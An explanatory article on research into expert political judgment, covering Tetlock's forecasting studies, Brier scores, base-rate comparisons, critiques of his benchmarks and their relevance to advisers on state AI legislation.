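# Expert Political Judgment Research and Whether Policy Intuition Can Be Trusted

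## What policy judgment is and how its accuracy is measured

Research on expert political judgment studies how well people who follow politics for a living can predict it, and how to measure their accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known project in the field in the 1980s, and found that most political experts struggled to beat simple statistical rules. This matters to anyone who relies on political advice, including the legislators and officials who now write rules for artificial intelligence (AI). When an experienced adviser on AI governance says that a bill will backfire, they have to judge whether there is good reason to believe the prediction.

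Warnings of this kind are common. On 1 December 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology firms, released a survey of the year's AI bills in the American states. In *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, Jones (2026) summarizes the association's view that the bills address legitimate concerns, but that their broad definitions, complicated compliance rules and sweeping liability have unintended consequences for businesses and consumers. The association's members would bear much of the cost of complying, which is a reason for caution, though an interested party can still be right. The harder problem is that nobody can check the warning as it stands, because it gives no probability and no date by which the harm should appear. The association has been an advocate for more than fifty years, so its staff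 have seen many bills, but that experience doesn't show how well they predicted what became of them.

### The parts of a policy judgment

Policy judgment is the ability to choose well among policy options. A policy intuition is a policy judgment made without explicit reasoning, as when an adviser reads a bill and has a bad feeling about it. Both kinds of judgment draw on several abilities, and a person may have some of them and lack others.

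An adviser assessing a bill that would make large AI developers pay for yearly outside audits will want to know whether the legislature will pass it and whether a court will later strike it down. Answers to those questions are ordinary forecasts of events. The adviser will also want to know what effect the audits would have. An answer such as "the bill will backfire" is a conditional forecast, a prediction of what will happen if someone takes a given action. It also makes a comparison, since a bill backfires only if things turn out worse than they would have without it. Only one of those two outcomes can be observed, and if the bill dies in committee, the prediction can't be tested at all.

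Policy judgment also depends on values. Two advisers could agree that audits would catch a few dangerous systems and delay many useful products, but still disagree about whether to have them because one minds the delay more. Records of past outcomes can't settle that disagreement. Even saying that a bill would "backfire" assumes a view about what the bill is for.

Policy judgment also requires knowledge of how institutions work in practice, which often differs from how they work on paper. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, mentions two cases that show why this matters. In Maine, legislators passed a moratorium on data centers, but a veto stopped it. An adviser who counted the legislative votes perfectly would still have predicted the wrong outcome without some understanding of the governor's office. Colorado enacted broad rules against algorithmic discrimination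 (unfair treatment by automated decision systems) in 2024, but its legislators cut them back heavily after years of debate, so even a careful analysis of the 2024 text's effects would have covered rules that were later changed.

Older writing on policy divides judgment in much the same way. Orbus Software's *The Art of Judgment*, a paper for designers of business systems named after a book by Geoffrey Vickers, lists Vickers's three kinds of judgment: reality judgments about what is the case, value judgments about what ought to be, and instrumental judgments about the best means to an end. The division matters in practice because a good record in one part of policy judgment is only partial evidence about the rest. Someone who can predict a floor vote, for example, may have little idea how the law will affect small developers.

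### What AI governance advisers decide

AI governance uses laws, standards and company rules to shape how people build and use AI. *The US AI Policy Landscape*, a career guide, lists the White House, federal agencies, Congress, the major states and influential think tanks as the American institutions where this work could matter most. Some people there decide which broad goals to pursue, such as better coordination between AI companies. Others turn goals into concrete proposals or carry out laws.

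Many of the decisions now concern details. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, says the laws mainly cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois added yearly outside audits, while Connecticut, as Brennen notes, adopted only the whistleblower protections. An adviser in another state has to say which of these provisions to copy and how big a company must be before they apply. The adviser may also have to say whether the effort would achieve more on companion chatbots, where state legislators introduced more than a hundred bills in the first half of 2026 and enacted 14.

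Mistakes in such choices can go unnoticed for a while. *AI policy and strategy research*, from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports warnings from several experts that much AI governance research may prove useless, and adds that results take a long time to appear. The nonprofit's guide to government jobs, *AI policy in the US government*, says the risk of accidental harm is higher there than in most other governance work. It also says that carrying out policies is often a bigger bottleneck than having good ideas, which is a reason to count knowledge of institutions as part of policy judgment.

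Technical AI researchers use the term "research taste" for a similar-sounding ability to tell, before the work is done, which questions and approaches will prove fruitful. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a test that compares research proposals written by AI with what human research communities publish, treats taste as judgment about what to read, which problems to take up and which methods to try. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, include designing experiments and interpreting the results, but distinguish taste from the skill of writing the code. The AI researcher Neel Nanda, in *My Research Process*, defines taste more broadly still, to cover every open-ended decision in a project, including which odd result deserves a second look, and regards it as one of the hardest research skills to learn. Policy judgment and research taste both involve committing to a view before the evidence is available.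 That similarity is a reason to compare them, but it doesn't show that a person who has one has the other.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasting events is the only part of policy judgment with a settled method of measurement. The forecaster gives a probability on a question that will have a clear answer, and someone later compares that probability with the outcome. A single forecast isn't enough. Friedman points out in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* that if a general puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and loses, it is hard to say whether the general judged badly or had bad luck. The difference starts to show across a hundred such forecasts.

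Two qualities matter in a set of forecasts, calibration and discrimination, and an adviser can have either without the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the bills that a well-calibrated adviser gives a 70% chance should pass. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

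The Brier score combines them in one number. For yes/no questions, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), square it, and average the squares over all the forecasts:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. Zero is perfect, 1 is as wrong as possible, and a person who always says 50% gets 0.25, because every squared gap is 0.5² = 0.25. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains that the original formula adds the squared gaps for "yes" and for "no", so the same forecasts score exactly twice as high, on a scale from 0 to 2. Researchers still use both versions, so a reader comparing two published scores has to check the scale first.

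An invented example shows what the score measures. Three advisers forecast whether each of ten bills will pass, and five do. Adviser A gives five bills an 80% chance, and four of them pass. A gives the other five a 20% chance, and one of them passes. Adviser B gives every bill a 50% chance. Adviser C sorts the bills into the same two groups as A, but gives the first group a 100% chance and the second 0%.

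| Adviser | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A (80% or 20%) | 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.60 | 0.16 |
| B (always 50%) | 10 × 0.25 = 2.50 | 0.25 |
| C (100% or 0%) | 8 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.00 | 0.20 |

B is perfectly calibrated, since half of the bills with a 50% forecast passed. But B's forecasts don't help a campaigner who has time to fight only three of the bills choose which three. C knows exactly as much as A about which bills are likelier to pass, but scores worse because C's forecasts are certain. C's penalty is 0.04 smaller than A's on each of the eight bills that went the expected way, or 0.32 in total, but 0.36 larger on each of the two surprises, or 0.72 in total.

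A standard piece of algebra splits the score so that this loss is visible. As Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, set it out:

Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − discrimination

Uncertainty is the score of a "base rate judge", somebody who gives every bill the overall pass rate. With half of the bills passing it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and it is the same for all three advisers. Discrimination depends on how far the pass rate in each group lies from the overall rate. For A and C the groups passed at 80% and 20%, each 0.3 away from 50%, which gives 0.3² = 0.09. B has only one group and gets zero. Miscalibration is the squared gap between what the adviser said about a group and what happened in it. A has none. C said 100% where 80% passed and 0% where 20% passed, a gap of 0.2 both times, so 0.04. The totals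 come out as before:

- A: 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16
- B: 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25
- C: 0.25 + 0.04 − 0.09 = 0.20

So the knowledge that A and C share is worth 0.09, and C throws away nearly half of it by overconfidence.

For someone who says only 100% or 0%, the Brier score is the share of calls that were wrong, so that person must be right more than three times in four to beat B. If C had been right about seven of the ten bills instead of eight, C would have scored 0.30, worse than B, despite doing better than guessing. The same calls made at 70% and 30% would have scored 0.21. The national security officials in Friedman's surveys could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they were so overconfident that their scores averaged 0.280, also worse than B's.

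The American meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not manipulate. If the real chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The forecaster cannot control the first term, and the second is zero only when q equals p, so exaggerating and hedging both worsen the expected score. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) says that a forecaster is "fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

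### What to compare a score with

A Brier score means little without a comparison. The comparison is usually with a simple mechanical rule, such as giving every outcome equal odds, predicting "no change" from the present, or using the base rate, which is how often the event happens in similar cases. In the invented example, B's 50% matched both equal odds and the base rate, since half of the bills passed.

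Real bills rarely split so evenly between passing and failing. State lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 144 of them, about 12%, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by the legislative tracker MultiState.ai. An adviser who gave every bill a 0% chance of passing would have been right 88% of the time without any skill, with a Brier score of about 0.12. A forecast of 12% for every bill would have scored slightly better, at about 0.105. Adviser A's 0.16 looked good for ten bills of which half passed, but it would be a poor score for the full set of 2025 bills.

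The base rate depends on which cases count as similar. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), followed only bills that could affect private companies' development or use of AI, and found that 20 of 210 (around 9%) passed. MultiState.ai's figures for 2024 were 99 laws out of 634 bills, or 16%. Trackers also disagree about what counts as an AI law. For 2025, Brennen counts 159 and MultiState.ai counts 144. A bill with a powerful sponsor presumably belongs to a class with a higher passage rate, but deciding which class requires judgment.

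Brier saw a related difficulty in weather forecasting. In a run of ten real forecasts, it rained three times. Forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale, but nobody knew in advance that the figure would be 30%. A forecaster using a long-run rate of, say, 20% would have scored 0.44. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so they contained a good deal of information that neither constant forecast had.

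Ten forecasts are still very few. Even if each of A's five 80% bills independently had an 80% chance of passing, exactly four would pass only about 41% of the time. A person who tossed a coin to call ten bills with even odds of passing would get eight or more right about once in eighteen tries. Far more than eighteen people in a state capital have opinions about bills, so a few of them will have excellent short records by luck.

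Longer records raise a different problem because they tend to mix topics. An adviser might forecast a vote one month and a court ruling or a company's next release the month after. Merkle and Hartman explain that the split into calibration and discrimination assumes "yes" means the same sort of thing in every question. That assumption fails for mixed questions, since even "Will the bill pass?" and "Will the bill fail?" are about the same event but have opposite base rates. They propose computing the split under many different choices of which answer counts as "yes" and averaging the results.

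Tetlock dealt with the shortage of data mainly by running the project for almost twenty years. Collins describes the procedure in *Expert Political judgment*. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground at the next election, hold its position or strengthen it. Tetlock then scored the answers for calibration and discrimination. An adviser who knows nothing should give each outcome a probability of one third, and any expert ought to be able to beat that rule.

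## What Tetlock's study of political experts found

The average expert in Tetlock's study only narrowly beat that rule. A rule that always predicted more of the same did slightly better than the experts, and formal statistical models did much better. Tetlock published the results in his 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, which people have often cited for a harsher verdict than its data support.

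### Who took part and what they predicted

Tetlock got the idea for the study from serving on a National Research Council committee on American-Soviet relations, where he was the most junior member in 1984, at age 30. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (Epstein, 2019), renowned specialists on the committee made confident predictions that contradicted one another, and counterarguments didn't change their minds.

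Tetlock then recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends. According to Gardner and Tetlock's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), they were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they took part anonymously. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged more than 12 years' experience in their specialties.

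The three possible outcomes often amounted to "better", "same" and "worse". Collins gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The answers usually became known one, three or five years later. Tetlock asked each person about regions and subjects inside and outside their field, so the same people were specialists on some questions and well-informed outsiders on others. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, add that he asked how they had arrived at their forecasts and how they explained the ones that failed.

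The book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, explains why the study had to be so large. Tetlock expected experts who did badly to complain that a standard question had missed the subtleties of their case. Any one of these complaints might be fair, but he hoped the quirks of particular cases would cancel out across a great many experts and questions.

Published accounts disagree about how many forecasts there were. Gardner and Tetlock say some 28,000, and *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), a later paper Tetlock co-wrote, says about 29,000. Tschoegl and Armstrong say 82,361. The smaller totals probably count questions answered, while the larger one counts every probability. *Why experts get future wrong* (2011), a review of a book by Gardner, gives the smaller total as exactly 27,451. Three probabilities for each of those would make 82,353, eight short of the larger figure,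 and Epstein calls the 82,361 "probability estimates". (The other eight may come from a few questions with a different number of options.) The larger number makes the study sound about three times bigger than it was, because the three probabilities had to add up to one, so the first two determined the third.

### Equal odds and the dart-throwing chimpanzee

The equal-odds rule matches what a chimpanzee would do, on average, by throwing darts at the three outcomes. This comparison made the study famous, and it was the headline finding in *Everybody's an Expert*, Menand's *New Yorker* review. Menand reported that the experts were less well calibrated than if they had given every outcome one third, and concluded that people who study the world for a living are "poorer forecasters than dart-throwing monkeys".

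That conclusion doesn't follow, because the chimp's calibration is guaranteed to be perfect. One of the three outcomes happens each time, so across all the questions exactly a third of the outcomes happen, matching the probability the chimp gives each one. Its discrimination is zero, like Adviser B's. Any expert who gives unequal probabilities risks some miscalibration, so the fair test is whether the gain in discrimination outweighs the loss in calibration.

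Lehrer went further in his introduction to a *Wired* interview with Tetlock, writing that the pundits picked the right answer less than 33% of the time. A poor probability score doesn't imply that either. Suppose an expert always puts 80% on a favorite outcome and 10% on each of the other two. The squared gaps for the three outcomes add up to 0.06 when the favorite happens and 1.46 when it doesn't. The chimp gets 0.67 every time. If the expert's favorite happens half the time, far more often than chance, the expert averages 0.76 and still scores worse than the chimp. To score better, the expert has to be right about 57% of the time or be less sure.

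The experts seem to have been too sure. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened anyway, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not happen. If "sure" meant exactly 100%, miscalibration added 0.27², or about 0.07, to the Brier score of those "sure" forecasts, on the 0-to-1 scale. But the same figures are also evidence that the experts knew something. Their sure things happened 73% of the time and the events they dismissed happened 15% of the time, while labels assigned at random would have produced about the same rate for both. Some of the gap may come from easy calls that any newspaper reader could have made.

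Tetlock helped to spread the joke himself. *Superforecasting*, in a passage that Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* reproduce, gives the punch line of the earlier study as the average expert being roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimp. It then warns that the average hides two groups. One did no better than random guessing, and worse on longer-range questions, while the other beat it by a modest margin. (The two groups differed in how they thought, and Tetlock called them hedgehogs and foxes.)

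In 2023, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complained in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers "often exaggerated how poorly experts performed". They said the 2005 study did not show that experts were no better than dart-tossing chimps. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock objected to people using his 2005 book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit. He didn't promise that the experts would be right, but he thought it dangerous to disregard them completely.

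### Simple rules and statistical models

The chimp was the weakest rule Tetlock tried. A stronger one predicts that recent trends will continue, which requires no knowledge of politics beyond the recent past. Gardner and Tetlock say the average expert did slightly worse than this rule. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge, in the same paper that rejects the chimp summary, that the experts also had trouble beating base rates when they forecast economic indicators and changes of leader or policy.

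The experts' forecasts were wrong in large part because they expected too much change. LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment* reports that forecasters in general gave change too high a probability and the status quo too low a one, and that specialists did this more than people from outside the field. This may be because a specialist knows of more ways a government could fall, and each makes a fall easier to imagine. The same habit would make forecasts of state AI bills less accurate, since most of those bills fail.

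Formal statistical models did best of all, and Gardner and Tetlock say they beat every group of experts, including the better one. Collins identifies them as generalized autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a quantity from its own recent values and those of related quantities. Such a model might forecast next year's growth from the last few years' growth, interest rates and trade. This result is more damaging to the experts than the comparison with the chimp, but the models need a series of past numbers, which exists for inflation and government debt but hardly for the first law of its kind.

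Critics dispute whether these rules are a fair test of expertise. Even if they are, some experts may be good despite a low average. According to LeCompte's review, people who did well on short-range questions also tended to do well on long-range ones and on subjects outside their own field. This wouldn't have happened if accuracy had been luck.

### Specialists, outsiders and students

Tetlock also compared the experts with undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters. Collins calls the students' performance "truly woeful", and the experts did much better. Summaries of the book tend to leave this out, although it is the clearest evidence in the study that knowing about politics helps people predict it.

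However, additional knowledge soon adds little to predictive accuracy. Specialists answering questions in their own field did about as well as professionals from other fields. Menand quotes Tetlock as saying that "diminishing marginal predictive returns for knowledge" set in "disconcertingly quickly", and that there is no reason to think contributors to leading journals read a new situation better than journalists or attentive readers of *The New York Times*. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Tetlock traced the comparison with newspaper readers to a lunch companion in Berkeley in the late 1980s, who guessed that the average political expert would struggle to beat such a reader. The outsiders whom Tetlock actually scored against specialists were themselves highly educated professionals, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary readers than the comparison suggests.

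Other signs of status were no better at predicting accuracy. According to Collins, years of experience made no difference, and Gardner and Tetlock put the predictive value of doctorates, professorships and Nobel Prizes at close to zero. Fame may be a bad sign, since LeCompte notes that forecasters who were more prominent in the media were also more overconfident. Editors want guests with clear and dramatic views, and the forecasters who are most certain of such views are often too certain.

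For a legislator choosing between advisers on AI, long service on technology bills is therefore weak evidence of how well someone will predict the next one. This doesn't extend to every possible adviser, because the study compared specialists with clever, informed people. Someone who has never followed a legislature may predict more like the undergraduates.

The main study also provides little evidence about long-term forecasting. Tetlock and colleagues say the 2005 book had no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond three or five years. They disagree with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote in his introduction to Tetlock's *How to Win at Forecasting* that the 2005 book had shown accurate long-term political forecasting to be close to impossible. But Tetlock had also run a small side exercise with longer horizons, and the last of its 25-year questions came due in 2022.

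In that exercise, 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and prove it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. Tetlock counted 15 of the 47 as specialists on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group as specialists on borders and secession. The table below gives the averages over all three horizons on the 0-to-1 Brier scale. Higher is better for discrimination, and lower is better for the other two columns.

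| Questions | Forecasters | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders and secession | Others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists scored twice as high as the others on discrimination, and nearly all of their lead came from these questions. They also beat a base-rate rule that had the unfair advantage of using the actual number of countries that changed status. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger because that would make their field look more important. Both groups overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but specialists did so less. On borders, both groups beat the base rate, and specialists did not do detectably better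 than the others.

Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) changed their nuclear status during the period, so the result depends heavily on what a few specialists thought about three cases. The forecasters also worked fast, on a scale with no step between 0 and 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and present the exercise mainly as a reason to do a better one. Still, the result is enough to cast doubt on the idea that specialists never have an edge. It would have been hard to guess beforehand that they would have one on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

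### Social scientists' forecasts of social trends

The closest modern parallel to Tetlock's study is a large test of predictions about societal change, organized by the psychologist Igor Grossmann. It began with the COVID-19 pandemic, when psychologists predicted in the media how the pandemic would change society, often on matters outside their expertise (PsyPost, *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change*, 2023). *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reported the results.

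Teams of researchers forecast 12 monthly series for the United States, covering life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on social media, support for each main party, political polarization, and several measures of racial and gender bias. Every team received the same past data, starting in January 2017. In the first tournament, 86 teams forecast each month from May 2020 to April 2021. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six of those months, with half a year of pandemic data available. These teams had to predict a number for each month, whereas Tetlock's experts only had to say which of three things would happen.

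The measure of error was correspondingly different:

Scaled error = average size of the forecaster's misses / average month-to-month change in the past data

A score of 1 means that the forecasts missed by as much as predicting "same as last month" would have missed in the earlier data. In the first tournament, the average team did worse than that on nine of the 12 series. This was a hard standard to meet, because the score divides the teams' errors in the first year of the pandemic by the errors that "same as last month" would have made in the calm years before it.

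A fairer comparison was with three mechanical rules that forecast the same months as the scientists. One used the historical average, one continued from the latest value with random steps like those in the past, and one extended a straight line through past data. In the first tournament, the scientists clearly beat all three on only one series, explicit bias about gender and careers. In the second, they did so on five, all measures of racial or gender bias. On political polarization, a subject social scientists might be expected to know, the straight line's error in the second tournament was about half theirs. Even against the top five forecasts for each series, chosen afterwards, the straight line won roughly half the time.

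The Forecasting Collaborative also gave the first tournament's data and questions to 802 members of the public. Overall, the scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did better on four series (life satisfaction, polarization and the two measures of gender bias) and no better on the other eight. Tetlock's experts had a much clearer lead over the Berkeley undergraduates. One possible reason for the difference is that everyone in the later study saw the same recent figures, so a member of the public could forecast fairly well by extending the trend, without knowing any social science.

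Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, as were teams with experience of earlier forecasting tournaments, but each factor explained 1% or less of the variation in accuracy. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy. This matters for the adviser with a bad feeling about a bill, because listeners often have only the strength of that feeling to judge it by.

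The teams' methods made more difference. About half the teams relied on theory or intuition instead of building a model from the data. In the first tournament, those teams did not significantly outperform the public, while the teams that used past data did. Simpler statistical methods beat more complicated ones. These are correlations, and the researchers who chose to model the data may have been better forecasters to begin with.

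In the second tournament, returning teams could also compare their earlier forecasts with what had happened and revise them. The 180 revised forecasts were much more accurate than the originals, but 34 teams that joined only for the second tournament did just as well. The improvement seems to have come from six more months of data, which the newcomers also had. There is no sign that seeing their own mistakes helped the returning teams any further.

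## Whether simple baselines are a fair test of experts

Several scholars accept Tetlock's figures but think he compared experts with the wrong benchmarks or recruited the wrong experts. The journal *Critical Review* held a symposium on his book in 2010, and Tetlock replied. He and Gardner answered more critics the following year. The best-known objection came from the economist Bryan Caplan, who admired the book and calls himself a big defender of experts.

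### Hard questions and helpful answer options

Caplan (2007), in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, complains that Tetlock's questions were "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he attributes the difficulty to a rule in the book's appendix, meant to avoid irritating respondents, that questions had to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. He assumes "dumb" meant dumb to a typical expert, so the rule removed the questions on which experts agree, where they would have beaten random guessing most easily. The political scientist Paul Quirk developed the objection and added that politicians seize on experts' most extreme views and overlook what experts agree on.

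An invented example shows how much the choice of questions can matter. An expert answers ten hard yes/no questions with 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a "coin" rule that always says 50%. Now add ninety easy questions, such as whether Norway will announce a nuclear weapon next year, and suppose that the expert rightly gives each a 1% chance. If none of the ninety events happens, each adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the expert's total:

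- Expert: (10 × 0.25 + 90 × 0.0001) / 100 ≈ 0.025
- Coin: (100 × 0.25) / 100 = 0.25

The expert's score is now ten times better than the coin's. (If 1% of the easy events did happen, the expert would average about 0.034.) But a rule that uses the base rate for each kind of question also gives 50% on the hard ones and 1% on the easy ones, so it gets the same score as the expert. So Caplan's objection shows that experts can beat chance, but not that they can beat base rates.

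The expert would beat a cruder rule that forecast the overall base rate for every question. If five of the hard events happened and none of the easy ones, that rate would be 5%, and the rule would score 0.0475. The expert could beat it just by telling the easy questions from the hard ones, which any newspaper reader could do in this example.

Caplan objects that Tetlock's three answer options kept even the chimp's random guesses reasonable, whereas someone asked to name a figure for economic growth might say 40%. Suppose a question listed ten bands of growth, only four of them realistic. An expert who knew only which four were realistic could put 25% on each and score 0.75 on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better, while the chimp would put 10% on all ten and score 0.90. When a question has only three options and all are realistic, that knowledge gives the expert no advantage, and both score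 0.67. Here too, a mechanical rule could identify the realistic bands from a table of past growth rates.

Difficulty also can't explain why the statistical models did so much better than the experts. If the outcomes had been impossible to predict, the models would have failed too.

Which baseline is fair depends on what people would rely on if they didn't ask an expert. A new legislator who thinks every AI bill is a toss-up will learn a lot from an experienced colleague who says that about one in eight passes, even if the colleague knows nothing else. A campaign group that already has the passage rates needs an adviser who can say which bills will pass. Caplan's strongest evidence concerns people like the new legislator. The Berkeley undergraduates in Tetlock's study, whom Caplan considers quite elite, did worse than the "chimp" baseline, which treats every outcome as equally likely.

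### Questions of intermediate difficulty

In their long-range exercise on nuclear weapons and borders, Tetlock and colleagues tried to avoid questions that were impossible to answer, such as who would be president of the United States in 25 years, or trivial, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. So they chose slow-moving subjects on which between 5% and 25% of the cases changed over 25 years, and mostly asked about countries where a change was at least imaginable.

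The scores below use the 0-to-1 Brier scale. The "no change" rule gives every event a 0% chance, so its score is the share of events that happened.

| Questions | Years ahead | No change | Base rate | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
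| Borders and secession | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders and secession | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders and secession | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Even the non-specialists beat both rules in every row but the first. That is less impressive than it looks, because the base-rate rule gave Sweden and Pakistan the same chance of going nuclear. Comparing specialists with other well-educated forecasters is a better test, and the specialists did better only on nuclear weapons.

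*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), a reply to three political scientists' comments on the exercise, lists the average 25-year forecasts for individual countries. Specialists gave Pakistan a 71% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power and North Korea 72%, while the others gave them 51% and 52%. Specialists also gave lower chances than the others did to most of the countries that did not become one, such as Saudi Arabia (6% against 14%) and Iraq (37% against 49%). On Iran, however, specialists were slightly less accurate, giving it 52% against the others' 46%.

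Tetlock and colleagues counted only the harder countries to check whether specialists had won just by dismissing easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil. Specialists were ahead on just the three countries that did go nuclear, but that proves little, since anyone who gave every country a high probability would do well on those three. The better evidence is that they stayed ahead after the researchers added Iran, and then other countries that monitoring agencies had been watching in 1997, such as Iraq and Libya.

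Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggested that the two subjects differ because expertise should help most where events follow regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. Experts have little advantage when the causes are obvious to everyone or vary too much from case to case for anyone to predict. Building a bomb requires particular materials and skills, and specialists know which governments have them. Borders move for many local reasons, and few people are experts on secession in both Sri Lanka and Spain. The explanation is plausible, but Treisman proposed it after seeing the results. Bills on AI seem to share features of both subjects, since every bill in a state must pass through the same formal steps, but the politics differ from one bill to the next.

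Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge serious flaws in the exercise. Besides the hurry and the crude probability scale, they list the small samples and the poor measure of expertise. Participants classified themselves as specialists, and in 1988 they did so by answering a single true-or-false question about their careers. Only four of the 13 participants that year counted as nuclear specialists, and only the 1988 group made forecasts about India. The long-range questions weren't planned as part of the main study, so Tetlock asked them when he had the chance. The researchers also concede that they biased the exercise toward predictability by choosing easy questions in a calm period of history.

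### Facts, theory and method

In *Judging Judgment* (2010), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who builds forecasting models from game theory, raises a different objection. He agrees that expert judgment predicts poorly, but is surprised that anyone expected otherwise. He thinks expertise means knowing an unusual number of facts about a subject, while predicting from those facts also takes a theory and a method that other people can check. In his view, Tetlock chose his experts more for their knowledge of facts than for their theory or method.

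Bueno de Mesquita's main example is the Cold War arms race. Liberal and conservative analysts agreed that the United States and the Soviet Union were piling up weapons. Liberals feared that the race would spiral out of control and predicted that arms-control treaties would save the world, while conservatives predicted that better weapons and firm alliances would keep the peace. Knowing more about the weapons would not have settled which side was right. Similarly, he thinks it makes as much sense to ask someone who studies why governments in general tighten or loosen their controls to forecast China's human rights policy as to ask a China specialist.

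This objection explains Tetlock's result more than it undermines it. Governments and newspapers mostly consult people like those in the study, so it matters how accurate such people are, even if a different group would have done better. Tetlock's economists and political scientists must also have known plenty of theory.

The nuclear forecasts are also a problem for anyone who values theory far above facts. Etel Solingen, another of the commentators, suspected that the non-specialists had relied on a popular theory that states build nuclear weapons when they feel insecure. If so, they should have given high chances of building them to rich or threatened countries that did not. Tetlock and colleagues found that the non-specialists did give most such countries somewhat higher chances than specialists did, for example 7% against 1% for Taiwan and 10% against 5% for Japan. Specialists seem to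 have given more weight to domestic politics and international sanctions. Bueno de Mesquita could answer that the non-specialists' theory was bad and that a better one would have beaten the specialists.

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange*, accept that combining experts' knowledge with formal theory might work best. They want a neutral referee to test this approach against strong competition, including the average of the same experts' forecasts, which is often hard to beat. In the long-range exercise, Tetlock and colleagues found that the average of enough forecasts beat both the typical individual and the base-rate rule, on both subjects and at every horizon. So even if one expert does no better than a simple rule, the average of several experts' forecasts may do better. But on borders, a group of non-specialists did slightly better than a group of specialists.

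A bad forecasting record doesn't refute the theory behind it, because other conditions never stay constant in the real world. Tetlock grants this in *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024). But he thinks the record matters when deciding how much to believe a theorist who predicts, in a policy debate, what each option would lead to.

### Disputed outcomes, near misses and false alarms

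An expert with a poor score can also complain that the scorer got the outcome wrong, or that history nearly went the other way. Tetlock and colleagues tested such complaints by changing the recorded outcomes and rescoring the long-range forecasts. India, for example, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not declare itself a nuclear power until its 1998 tests. When they counted India as a declared power from the start of the exercise, the five-year scores stayed at 0.02 for specialists and 0.03 for the others.

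The researchers found only one nuclear near miss that seemed at least moderately plausible, an Iranian bomb. If Iran had built one, the specialists' lead would have grown slightly, because they had rated the danger higher. If Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had also got the bomb in an arms race, the gap in Brier scores would have shrunk from 0.03 to 0.02. For border changes, the researchers imagined that Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had each broken away. Everyone's scores got slightly worse, and specialists still did no better than the others.

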